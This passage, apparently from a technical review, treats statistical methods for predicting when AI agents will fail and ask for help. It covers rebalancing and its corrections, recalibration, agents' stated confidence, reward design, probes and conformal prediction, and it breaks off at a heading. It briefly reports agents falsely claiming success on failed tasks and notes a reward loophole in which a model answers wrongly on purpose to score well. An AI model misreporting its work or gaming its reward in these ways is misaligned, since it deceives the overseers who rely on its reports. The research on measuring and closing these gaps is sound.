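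A model trained on too few failures cannot learn where they occur, and lowering the cut-off does not fix this. *When Is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015) points out that a learning algorithm often cannot generalize from a handful of cases. At a 1% failure rate, a sample of 300 tasks contains about three failures. If the tester has recorded 20 features of each task, several of them may separate those three from the rest by chance, and an algorithm designed to avoid overfitting will ignore them all and predict a 1% chance of failure for every task. The model's AUC on new tasks will then be about 0.5. More failures or better features might improve the model, but copying the three failures adds no information.

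Logistic regression, which models the log-odds of failure as a weighted sum of the features, has a further problem in small samples. King and Zeng showed in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001) that it tends to underestimate the probability of rare events. For a model with a constant term and no features, the average error in the log-odds is about

(p − 0.5) / (n × p × (1 − p)),

where p is the true failure rate and n the number of tasks. When failures are rare, this is close to −1 divided by twice the number of failures. With 100 failures the estimated odds are about 0.5% too low, and with ten they are about 5% too low. The error grows as the tester adds features, and King and Zeng give a formula for removing it. It is worth removing in a small dataset, but it cannot explain why a classifier clears all the long tasks. The 50% cut-off does that on its own.

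### Ways to rebalance

Random oversampling repeats the failures. The invented agent has 100 failures and 9,900 successes, so using each failure 99 times makes the classes equal. Random undersampling keeps all the failures and 100 randomly chosen successes, and discards the other 9,800.

SMOTE, short for synthetic minority oversampling technique, adds invented failures instead of copies. It picks a real failure A, picks another failure B from the five most similar to it, and places a new one at a random point between them:

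new failure = A + λ(B − A), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

SMOTE adds synthetic examples that fall between real ones. Given failed tasks of 40 and 60 steps, it might add a failed task of 47 steps that nobody ran. SMOTE dates from 2002, and more than 34,000 works cite it, according to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026).

Class weights leave the data alone and make errors on failures count for more in training. If q is the model's stated probability and y is 1 for a failure, training with a weight w on failures typically minimizes the sum over tasks of

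−[w × y × ln q + (1 − y) × ln(1 − q)].

Moving the threshold leaves the data and the model unchanged. The tester trains the model on the original tasks and replaces the 50% cut-off with one that reflects how bad each kind of error is.

### How rebalancing shifts the probabilities

With undersampling to 1:1, each success has a 1 in 99 chance of staying in the training data. The table shows the expected counts and the failure rates the model would learn from them.

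| Kind of task | Failures | Successes before | Successes kept | True rate | Learned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80 | 420 | 4.2 | 16% | 95% |
| Other | 20 | 9,480 | 95.8 | 0.21% | 17% |

Both learned rates are above 5%, so the agent asks about every task and incurs a total penalty of 10,000. Its AUC is still 0.88, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.20.

The size of the shift follows from the sampling. Let π₀ be the share of successes kept, here 1/99, and let γ be the failure rate in the balanced data for tasks whose true rate is p. Undersampling keeps every failure, so it divides only the successes, and the odds rise by the same factor for every kind of task:

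γ / (1 − γ) = (1/π₀) × p / (1 − p).

Solving for p gives the correction that Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015) derived in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*:

p = π₀γ / (π₀γ + 1 − γ).

For long tasks, γ is 0.950, so p is 0.0096 / (0.0096 + 0.0504), or 16%. For the other tasks, the formula converts 17% back to 0.21%. The agent again asks 500 times, and its cost returns to 900.

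The correction subtracts ln 99, about 4.6, from the log-odds of every prediction. King and Zeng applied the same subtraction to the constant term of a logistic regression. Class weights produce the same shift in a model flexible enough to fit each group's rate, because the weighted loss above is lowest when the predicted odds are w times the true odds.

The tester can also correct the threshold and leave the probabilities unchanged. A threshold of 5% true risk corresponds to 84% in the balanced model, so the agent should ask only when the model's prediction is above 84%. With the usual 50% cut-off, it would ask whenever the true risk is above the 1% base rate, no matter how harmful a failure would be or how disruptive it would be to ask.

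The table shows averages, and a single undersampled dataset may look quite different. The estimate for long tasks depends on how many long successes are kept, which is about four on average. The corrected risk is 29% if two are kept and 10% if seven are. Keeping 1,000 successes overall instead of 100 would leave about 42 long ones and make the estimate much steadier. The formula still applies, with π₀ = 1,000/9,900.

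### Why the formula fails for SMOTE

The formula assumes that rebalancing changes the proportion of failures in the data but not the distribution of their features. Random undersampling meets this assumption, but SMOTE does not, because it adds synthetic failures with combinations of feature values for which the agent may never have failed.

Suppose 100 of the ordinary tasks are of medium length, and the agent never fails at them. SMOTE adds 9,800 synthetic failures. If a tenth of these are of medium length, the training data for medium tasks contain 980 failures and 100 successes, so the model learns a risk of 91%. The formula lowers this to 9%, still above the threshold, so the agent asks for help with tasks it always completes.

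Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested the formula on models trained with SMOTE. It did not improve the average ECE, which went from 0.090 to 0.096, and on a dataset of incomes ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu hypothesizes that this happens because SMOTE changes the distribution of the positive cases. Theoretical work reviewed by Intharah and colleagues supports this hypothesis, since the points that SMOTE generates do not in general follow the distribution of the real minority class.

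The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Liu ran it only with gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Those models were already miscalibrated before resampling, with an average ECE of 0.082. The formula cannot correct that existing miscalibration, so some of its failure may have little to do with SMOTE.

### Tests on simulated and real patients

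Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated 24 scenarios, with 2,500 or 5,000 training cases, between 3 and 24 features, and events in 30%, 10% or 1% of cases. They repeated each scenario 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 new cases. Without rebalancing, the median calibration intercepts, which should be 0, were between −0.05 and 0.03. With oversampling, undersampling or SMOTE, the medians were −4.5 or lower at an event rate of 1%, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −0.7 or lower at 30%. The formula predicts shifts of −4.6, −2.2 and −0.8, so the change in class shares explains nearly all the error. No rebalancing method raised the median AUC, and undersampling often lowered it.

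They found the same pattern in data on 3,369 women with tumors on or near an ovary, a fifth of whom had malignant tumors. Without rebalancing, logistic regression detected 31% of the malignant tumors at a 50% cut-off. Rebalancing the data or lowering the cut-off to the base rate raised this to between 69% and 75%, while the AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. But the rebalanced models overstated the risk so much that using them to refer women with a predicted risk of at least 30% to a specialist would have been worse than referring no one.

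Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the simulations to six learning algorithms and 18 situations, with events in 50%, 20% or 2% of cases. On average, no rebalanced model was better calibrated than the untreated model from the same algorithm. They then trained models on 976 intensive-care patients and tested them on 33,122 others, and every rebalanced model overstated the risk of death. (Two of the researchers had worked on the earlier study, so the two are not fully independent.)

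Andersen and colleagues retrained published models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, using the original data and three versions balanced to 1:1. Oversampling lowered the AUC by 0.002, undersampling by 0.004 and SMOTE by 0.01, and the Brier scores rose by between 0.029 and 0.080. In a group of 45,431 adults, 4% of whom had undiagnosed diabetes, undersampling moved one model's calibration intercept from −0.20 to −3.42, close to the −3.4 that the formula predicts.

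Models trained without rebalancing were not always well calibrated either. A random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million readings had a calibration slope of 0.11, where 1 is correct. In a dataset on deaths from heart disease, the "original" model had an intercept of −3.30, close to what balancing would produce, possibly because its training already included class weights.

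The most extreme result comes from Liu, who compared methods on five public datasets with random forests and gradient boosting, repeating each test with ten random seeds. In the most imbalanced dataset, where successes outnumbered events 70 to 1, undersampling left only about 50 training cases and raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. To test whether the small sample was responsible, Liu trained a model on about 50 cases drawn in another way and got an ECE of 0.397. Liu concludes that the lack of data caused most of the increase.

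But the comparison sample was also balanced to 1:1, so it had the same shift in class shares, and the comparison can't separate the two causes. A model that learned nothing from balanced data would predict 50% for every case and have an ECE of 0.486 on this dataset. The shift alone could therefore produce an error as large as the one Liu found. Applying the correction formula to the undersampled model would have shown how much error remained.

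SMOTE had a lower ECE on the same dataset, 0.019, but this is still worse than predicting 0% for every case. Only 1.4% of the cases are events, so that prediction would have an ECE of 0.014.

### Whether SMOTE improves ranking

Rebalancing is worth the extra correction if it helps the model tell failures from successes. The largest independent benchmark found that it does. Intharah and colleagues report that Kovács tested 85 kinds of oversampling on 104 datasets in 2019, and that plain SMOTE raised the average AUC from 0.857 to 0.900 for support vector machines and from 0.812 to 0.881 for single decision trees. Liu also found a gain, from 0.850 to 0.867, but Andersen and colleagues found a small loss.

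Much of this disagreement comes from the learning algorithms. The table shows Carriero and colleagues' median results for the setting where 2% of cases were events and the training data held about 36 events.

| Algorithm | AUC, untreated | AUC, undersampling | AUC, SMOTE | Slope, untreated | Slope, SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 0.16 |
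| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.22 |

SMOTE helped the two algorithms that ranked worst without it and hurt XGBoost. None of the rebalanced models beat plain logistic regression on the original data. A tester whose support vector machine ranks badly could therefore switch algorithms instead of rebalancing, at least on data as simple as these simulations. Kovács's benchmark included no strong tree ensemble and no comparison with class weights or a tuned threshold.

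Some of the disagreement also comes from the choice of measure. Many studies use the G-mean, the square root of recall times the share of successes the model correctly predicts, with a cut-off of 50%. A model trained without resampling scores zero if it catches no failures at that cut-off, so almost any method that raises its predicted failure probabilities will appear to improve it. In a benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of comparisons by G-mean but only 49.7% by AUC. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the cut-off without resampling gave a higher G-mean than SMOTE.

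Studies that propose a new method are a poor guide to this question. Intharah and colleagues examined 69 of them, and 68 reported that their own method was the best overall. None of the 71 experimental studies in their collection measured calibration.

### Whether recalibration repairs the damage

Recalibration fits a second, much simpler model that turns stated probabilities into corrected ones, using cases with known outcomes. Platt scaling, which Platt designed in 1999 for support vector machines, fits a line:

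log-odds of failure = β₀ + β₁ × stated score.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. If four equal-sized groups of tasks, ordered from lowest to highest stated risk, fail 0%, 3%, 1% and 12% of the time, it merges the middle two, which are out of order, and assigns both a risk of 2%.

Liu reports that Platt scaling lowered the average ECE of the SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.025. Carriero and colleagues concluded that recalibration often fails to restore calibration, but they adjusted only the intercept. XGBoost with SMOTE had a slope of 0.22, so a 150-fold difference in predicted odds corresponded to only a threefold difference in the true odds. Adjusting the intercept multiplies all the predicted odds by the same factor, which leaves the differences between them too large. Platt scaling can correct this because it also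 fits the slope.

So the two findings are compatible, and neither shows that recalibration always works. Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE models, so the claim that recalibration also repairs undersampling depends on other work. The untreated models might have improved just as much if Liu had recalibrated them. Platt scaling also reduced the SMOTE models' AUC from 0.867 to 0.848, partly because recalibration used some of the training data. This removed their ranking advantage over the untreated models, whose AUC was 0.850.

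Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, proved that ordinary Platt scaling cannot correct a model that fits undersampled data perfectly. Undersampling shifts the log-odds by a constant. Correcting that shift requires a logistic regression on the log-odds of the predicted probability, but ordinary Platt scaling uses the probability itself.

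In the invented example, a line fitted to the balanced model passes exactly through both kinds of task, so the problem is invisible. It appears with a few tasks of a third kind, which have a true risk of 4%. The balanced model gives them 80%, which the line converts to 7.6%, so the agent asks when it should go ahead. The line also never goes above 20%, even for a task that is certain to fail. If the tester fits the line in log-odds instead, it gives the correct values everywhere.

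Phelps and colleagues then simulated undersampled models with various errors and measured how far each repair's probabilities were from the true ones. The table gives the root mean square error in percentage points, for an average risk of 2.1% and 100,000 cases to recalibrate on. The last column is for the method they recommend, which fits a smooth curve to the log-odds instead of a straight line.

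| Error in the undersampled model | Formula only | Platt | Isotonic | Platt on log-odds | Curve on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Probabilities too close to 50% | 1.30 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Probabilities too close to 0% and 100% | 5.69 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Random noise | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The correction formula is exact for a perfect model but by far the worst choice for one with systematic errors, where its error of 5.69 points is larger than the invented agent's whole threshold. Ordinary Platt scaling is excellent when the model's probabilities are too close to 50%. A tester seldom knows in advance which kind of error a model has, and the curve was never far from the best method.

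These methods all leave the order of the cases unchanged, apart from the ties that isotonic regression creates, so they cannot recover the four points of AUC that XGBoost lost with SMOTE.

### Recalibration needs failures of its own

Recalibration should use cases that the model did not train on. A model usually fits its training data better than new data, so its probabilities look more accurate on the training data than they are on new cases. The recalibration cases must also contain failures in their natural proportion, so the tester has to set aside some of the few failures available. The correction formula does not require this, because the tester knows π₀ exactly.

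If the tester sets aside 30% of the invented agent's tasks, 70 failures remain for training and 30 are available for recalibration. For rare failures, the standard error of a shift in log-odds is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures. Even if the tester fits only the shift, the corrected odds could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction with 30 failures, and by a factor of two with eight. Liu's most uneven dataset had 34 events, so each recalibration used about eight. The resulting ECEs of 0.004 and 0.006 are low, but the flat model's ECE is also low.

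Isotonic regression needs the most data because it has to estimate the height of every step. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, warn that it tends to overfit small datasets. In the simulation by Phelps and colleagues where events were rarest, 100,000 cases contained about 220 events, an average risk of 0.22%. With a perfect undersampled model, isotonic regression was typically off by 0.08 percentage points and Platt scaling on log-odds by 0.02. Few people testing agents will have even 220 failures to set aside for recalibration. They can make better use of the failures they have by rotating which part they set aside, so that each failure is used once for recalibration.

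The tester must set these test cases aside before any resampling. Otherwise, copies of the same failure can end up in both the training and test data, and the model appears to recognize failures it has only memorized. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE resample the whole dataset before splitting it. They also cite a review of more than 20 studies that predicted premature birth with nearly perfect results, which became much worse when the reviewers split the data before resampling.

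Recalibration also reproduces any errors in the labels. For example, if a judge wrongly marks some successes as failures, ordinary tasks can look several times riskier than they are.

### From patients to agents

Most of this evidence comes from medicine, and nearly all of the rest comes from other tabular data, such as credit records. The shift in odds is arithmetic, so it applies to agents as well as patients. Findings about how a particular algorithm reacts to rebalancing are less certain to carry over to agents, and Intharah and colleagues limit their conclusions to tabular data.

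A failure model for a language-model agent may have to work from text, which software represents as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The point halfway between the lists for two failed tasks may not correspond to any task a user could set. Studies reviewed by Intharah and colleagues found that, on data with very many features, SMOTE did little to help most classifiers and was less effective than random undersampling. Researchers who train deep networks on imbalanced classes more often change the loss or, as the correction formula does, adjust the outputs for the class shares.

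The blind-spot experiments on agents by Ramakrishnan and colleagues used oversampling with a random forest but reported no measure of calibration. Applying the formula to such a forest without first checking its calibration would be risky. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues, random forests often stayed well calibrated after oversampling, although the one they trained on real patient data did not. The simulated forests probably stayed calibrated because a fully grown tree keeps splitting until each group contains only one class, and repeating a failure inside a group of failures changes nothing. If a forest still gives long tasks the correct 16% after oversampling, the formula will reduce that to 0.19%, and the agent will never ask.

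## Language-model agents that predict their own failures

A language-model agent can act as its own failure model by stating its confidence, the probability that it will complete a task. Given the invented agent's costs, it should ask for help when this confidence is below 95%. This method requires no table of past failures, but agents tend to be far too confident. Better prompts help a little, and training on outcomes helps more but requires examples of failures.

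### Asking before, during and after a task

*Blind Spots* (2026) compares small and large models on command-line tasks. Each model receives only the task instructions and estimates its probability of success as a number between 0 and 1. Because the estimates vary at random, the paper averages five of them and compares the average with the model's success rate over repeated attempts.

An agent can update its stated confidence at each step of a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares three ways of getting this confidence from search agents: together with each action, in the text just before the action, or through a separate request afterwards. The choice made little difference. Confidence predicted the outcome weakly at first and much better near the end. Halfway through, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded.

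*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested estimates of an agent's chance of success made before, during and after its work. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that usually require changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model made the estimates. Before the attempt, it could read the existing code but not run it. During the attempt, it saw the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change with either an ordinary prompt or an instruction to look for bugs first.

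| Model | Actual success | Stated before | Stated after | Stated after bug search | ECE after | ECE after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.37 | 0.24 |

Seeing the finished work did not help the reviewers tell successes from failures. Their AUC was between 0.51 and 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 for predictions made before the attempt, although the samples were too small to establish a difference. In one task, the agent initially gave itself a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a plausible change, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the change failed. Confidence usually fell during the attempts, by about as much in successes as in failures.

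*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that agents overstate their chances, and it recommends recalibrating their confidence before using it for anything other than ranking. The AUCs reported by Kaddour and colleagues suggest that even the ranking may be poor on hard programming tasks.

### What the search for bugs changed

Telling a reviewer to look for bugs sometimes uncovered a real defect. In one case, a reviewer without that instruction gave a one-line change in a library catalog an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that later code would drop the new field and gave the change, which did fail, a 25% chance.

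For GPT, however, the prompt lowered confidence by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so it barely helped distinguish them. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates worked better, with an ECE of 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failures than on successes, which suggests the prompt helped distinguish them, but neither difference was statistically significant.

All these estimates were less accurate than a constant prediction. Predicting each model's overall success rate for every task would have given Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, whereas the best scores from any of the three prompts were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

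At least 65% of the attempts failed, so the results do not apply directly to an agent that rarely fails. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time, its average confidence can be at most one percentage point too high. A prompt that lowers every estimate could do harm. If the invented agent stated 99% for every task and the bug search lowered each estimate by 12 points, the agent would state 87% and ask about all 10,000 tasks.

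Rare failures may also come with less warning. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents that explicitly signal completion falsely reported success in 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. False reports were more common on easier tasks, because agents declared those finished after little exploration.

### Rewarding the true probability

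Developers can also train an agent to state better numbers. Let Y be 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let c be the stated confidence. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², which is one minus the Brier score. If the true probability of success is p, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals p, so the agent maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability. A reward with this property is a proper scoring rule.

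Other plausible rewards lack this property. A reward of 1 − |c − Y| has an expected value of 1 − p + c(2p − 1), which rises with c whenever p is above one half. Under this reward, the invented agent would state 100% confidence for long tasks, where it succeeds 84% of the time. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that two published training methods use improper rewards. One of these methods penalizes the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy.

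Rewarding calibration alone has a loophole, because a model can give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed it by adding a point for a correct answer:

reward = Y − (c − Y)².

If the agent honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more on average. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it fails here because its penalties have no limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5 ≈ −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

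Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. Its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers, and its accuracy was nearly the same (62% versus 63%). On six other sets of questions, its ECE rose to 0.21, which was still better than the other model's 0.46.

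### Training on how whole attempts end

An agent takes many steps before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains the confidence at each step to predict that final outcome:

1. The agent attempts the same task six times. With each action, it states its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed.
2. When an attempt ends, its success or failure becomes the label for every step in it.
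3. Each step earns the Brier reward, a small bonus for stating the number in the right format and one further bonus. In two of the four versions tested, the further bonus is for avoiding extreme confidence. In the other two, it is for differing from the group's average confidence.
4. The training algorithm compares each step with the average for the six attempts, and makes outputs that did better than average more likely:

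credit for a step = (Y − average Y) + (step's reward − average reward).

The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), uses several attempts per task anyway, so the labels require no extra work.

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. On 128 new tasks, the untrained agent succeeded in 20% of attempts. Four versions of the training cut the expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and success rates stayed about the same.

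Hathidara acknowledges that much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. (Failed attempts last longer, so they contribute more steps.) Always predicting 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained versions scored between 0.044 and 0.054. The first three steps provide better evidence of learning. Among the 10% of those steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

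The bonus for avoiding extremes, 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), is largest at 50% confidence, and adding it makes the reward improper. An agent with a chance p of success now maximizes its expected reward by stating (p + 0.2) / 1.4. For a success rate of 5.7% this is 18%, close to the 16% average stated by the agent trained with the Brier reward and this bonus. On ordinary tasks, the invented agent would learn to state 86% instead of 99.8%, and it would ask about everything. A user who knows the formula can reverse it to recover p.

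In a separate test with recorded attempts at online shopping tasks, Hathidara compared six forms of reward, including absolute error, which is improper. The AUCs (0.82 to 0.88) were too close to distinguish the rewards, and Hathidara concludes that the form matters little. That holds for ranking, but AUC doesn't measure whether an improper reward distorted the probabilities.

### Depth, difficulty and foresight

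An agent's confidence that predicts the outcome may reflect any of three skills. The agent may know how long the attempt has run, which helps because successful attempts usually end sooner. It may know which tasks are hard. Or it may have foresight, the ability to tell which attempt at a given task will fail. Hathidara separates these skills by computing the AUC over different sets of steps.

| Steps compared | Skills that can help | Untrained | Four trained versions |
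|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | All three | 0.74 | 0.74–0.80 |
| First step of each attempt | Difficulty, foresight | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Task averages over the first three steps | Difficulty | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| First three steps, same task | Mostly foresight | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Same task and same step number | Foresight | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

A rule that simply ranks early steps above late ones has an AUC of 0.82 over all steps, higher than any agent's. The clearest gain from training is at the first step, where every attempt has taken the same number of steps, so the agent learned to recognize hard tasks sooner.

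Foresight improved least. On the 7 to 13 tasks that had both successes and failures before and after training, the AUC for the first three steps fell slightly in all four versions, though chance could explain the drops. In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, the AUC rose by 0.07 on the tasks that allowed a comparison, but the trained agent still averaged only 0.51, compared with 0.52 for an agent rewarded only for format.

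In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in much larger collections of attempts. In their example, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these rates has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts and 0.50 within each task. More than 99.9% of the pairs compared in an ordinary AUC on these collections were attempts at different tasks or by different models. The monitors they tested had within-task AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.55 early in an attempt.

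Knowing which tasks are hard is enough for an agent that decides before starting a task whether to ask. The length model can't predict which long tasks will fail, yet it cuts the invented agent's total cost from 2,000 to 900. Perfect foresight about long tasks would cut it to 480, because the agent would ask about only the 80 that were going to fail.

Weak predictions of failure are of little use for stopping attempts early. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded attempts under a fixed computing budget and found that early stopping let the agent solve more tasks only when the AUC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Using difficulty to choose which tasks to attempt worked much better. In one test, the agent solved 162 tasks this way, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn.

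A warning can also spoil an attempt that would have succeeded. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) argues that the benefit of warnings depends on how often they rescue failing attempts compared with how often they disrupt successful ones. If an attempt has a 16% chance of failing, a warning helps on balance only if its chance of rescuing a failing attempt is more than five times its chance of disrupting a successful one. If the chance of failing is 1%, the ratio must be above 99.

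### When nearly every attempt succeeds

If every task has a 1% chance of failure, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no failure (0.99⁸). In the invented example, where failures cluster in the long tasks, the figure is 95%. The agent can learn from groups without failures that those tasks are fairly safe. But these groups always favor higher confidence over lower confidence, and the agent can learn where to be careful only from groups that contain a failure.

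The Brier reward also gives the agent little incentive to state accurate probabilities. An agent that always states 100% earns 0.9900 on average, while the best possible agent, which states the correct probability for each kind of task, earns 0.9913.

An agent that has settled on stating 100% confidence may also never try another number. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. They proved that training can change how likely a model is to state a given number only in proportion to how often the model already states it. For example, if an agent states a number other than 100% once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts contain no other number for training to reward. Training one of the models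 with the reward of Damani and colleagues lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUC.

Before training with the reward, they teach the model to use the whole confidence scale. They collect 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target to the average of the question's success rate and that answer's result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). They then train the model on equal numbers of answers for each target, letting it imitate the reasoning only from correct answers. On mathematics problems, this extra stage lowered the ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised the AUC from 0.82 to 0.86. The untrained model got about 40% of those problems wrong, so answers with low targets were easy to collect. At a failure rate of 1%, collecting 1,000 wrong answers would take about 100,000 attempts.

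Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoid the need to try different numbers. They reserve two symbols in the model's vocabulary, H and L, and compute the confidence from the probabilities the model gives them:

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L)).

Each outcome can then adjust c directly. On mathematics and programming problems, this method had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared. However, it does not fully solve the problem of an agent that is already certain, because the size of each adjustment is proportional to c(1 − c). A failure at 99.9% confidence changes the model's internal scores less than a hundredth as much as a failure at 50%.

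### Giving failures more weight

Two of Hathidara's four versions give the successes and failures in a group equal total weight. In a group of eight with one failure, the failure gets a weight of 4 and each success about 0.57. On ALFWorld, where successes were rare, the equal-weight version with the bonus for avoiding extremes worked about as well as the ordinary Brier reward with the same bonus.

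For an agent that rarely fails, the weights would distort the probabilities much as rebalanced training data do. Under the weighting formula, a kind of task with a 1% risk of failure would get a predicted risk of about 7%, so the invented agent would ask about it needlessly. The previous section's correction for rebalanced data would not fix this, because the weights differ from group to group.

Another approach is to train on harder tasks. Hathidara used 45 tasks that the agent had solved on some attempts and failed on others. To find that many, the invented agent would need to try about 840 random tasks eight times each, and most of the 45 would be long. This selection distorts the agent's probabilities only if the agent can't recognize what makes the chosen tasks hard, in which case it will learn to doubt easy tasks that look similar.

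### Reading the model's internal states

A language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may contain information about its errors that does not appear in its output. A probe is a small model that uses these activations to predict success or failure. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), probes were right about whether an answer was valid 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own stated judgments.

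Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, applied probes before the model generated any text. At that point, a probe can detect only how hard the task is for the model, since every attempt starts from the same state. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the AUC on mathematics problems was 0.78 when the model reasoned briefly and succeeded 86.6% of the time. With long reasoning, success rose to 92.0% and the AUC fell to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached an AUC of 0.76 with long reasoning but only 0.67 with medium-length reasoning, so some of the variation may be noise.

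Probes can also read an agent's states as it works. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), the probe averages the states at all of an agent's actions except the final submission, so its prediction comes too late to prevent much wasted work. The probe in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) gives a robot a failure score at every step. It is trained with failures weighted by the ratio of the class sizes. Like rebalancing, this weighting inflates the predicted risk when failures are rare, unless it is corrected.

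Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that probes of two programming agents' internal states could barely predict, early in an attempt, whether it would fail. Among attempts at the same task, the probes had average AUCs of about 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The states did contain information about how long the attempt had run and which software project it concerned. These findings do not contradict those of Lugoloobi and colleagues, whose probes compared different problems, but they cast doubt on claims that a probe can detect a failing attempt from its first steps.

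The failures of more capable agents were also harder to predict. Among 17 models, the weakest had a within-task AUC of 0.83, and the two strongest had 0.44 and 0.49. The models differed in other ways too, so greater capability may not be the cause.

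## Conformal methods for warning of failure

Unlike the failure models so far, conformal prediction can guarantee that the agent will catch a chosen share of future failures on average. It uses labeled cases to set a threshold on any score meant to indicate failure, however poor the score is. The guarantee holds if future failures resemble the labeled ones. The number of false alarms depends on how good the score is.

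### From a score to a set of answers

The most common form, split conformal prediction, works on top of an existing model. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, use it to screen molecules for drug research, in four steps:

1. Define a score that is high when an answer fits a case badly. The usual choice is s(x, y) = 1 − (the model's probability of answer y for case x).
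2. Set aside a calibration set, n cases with known answers that the model has not trained on, and compute the score of each correct answer.
3. Sort these scores and take the kth smallest as the threshold. Here k is (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up, and a is the share of errors the user will accept.
4. For a new case, output every answer whose score is at or below the threshold. These answers form the prediction set.

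The set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − a, even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. The proof assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the n calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. (Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.) The score of the new case's correct answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The set contains the correct answer whenever this score is among the k smallest, which happens with probability k/(n + 1), and k/(n + 1) is at least 1 − a. Ties can only raise this probability.

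### High coverage without a single warning

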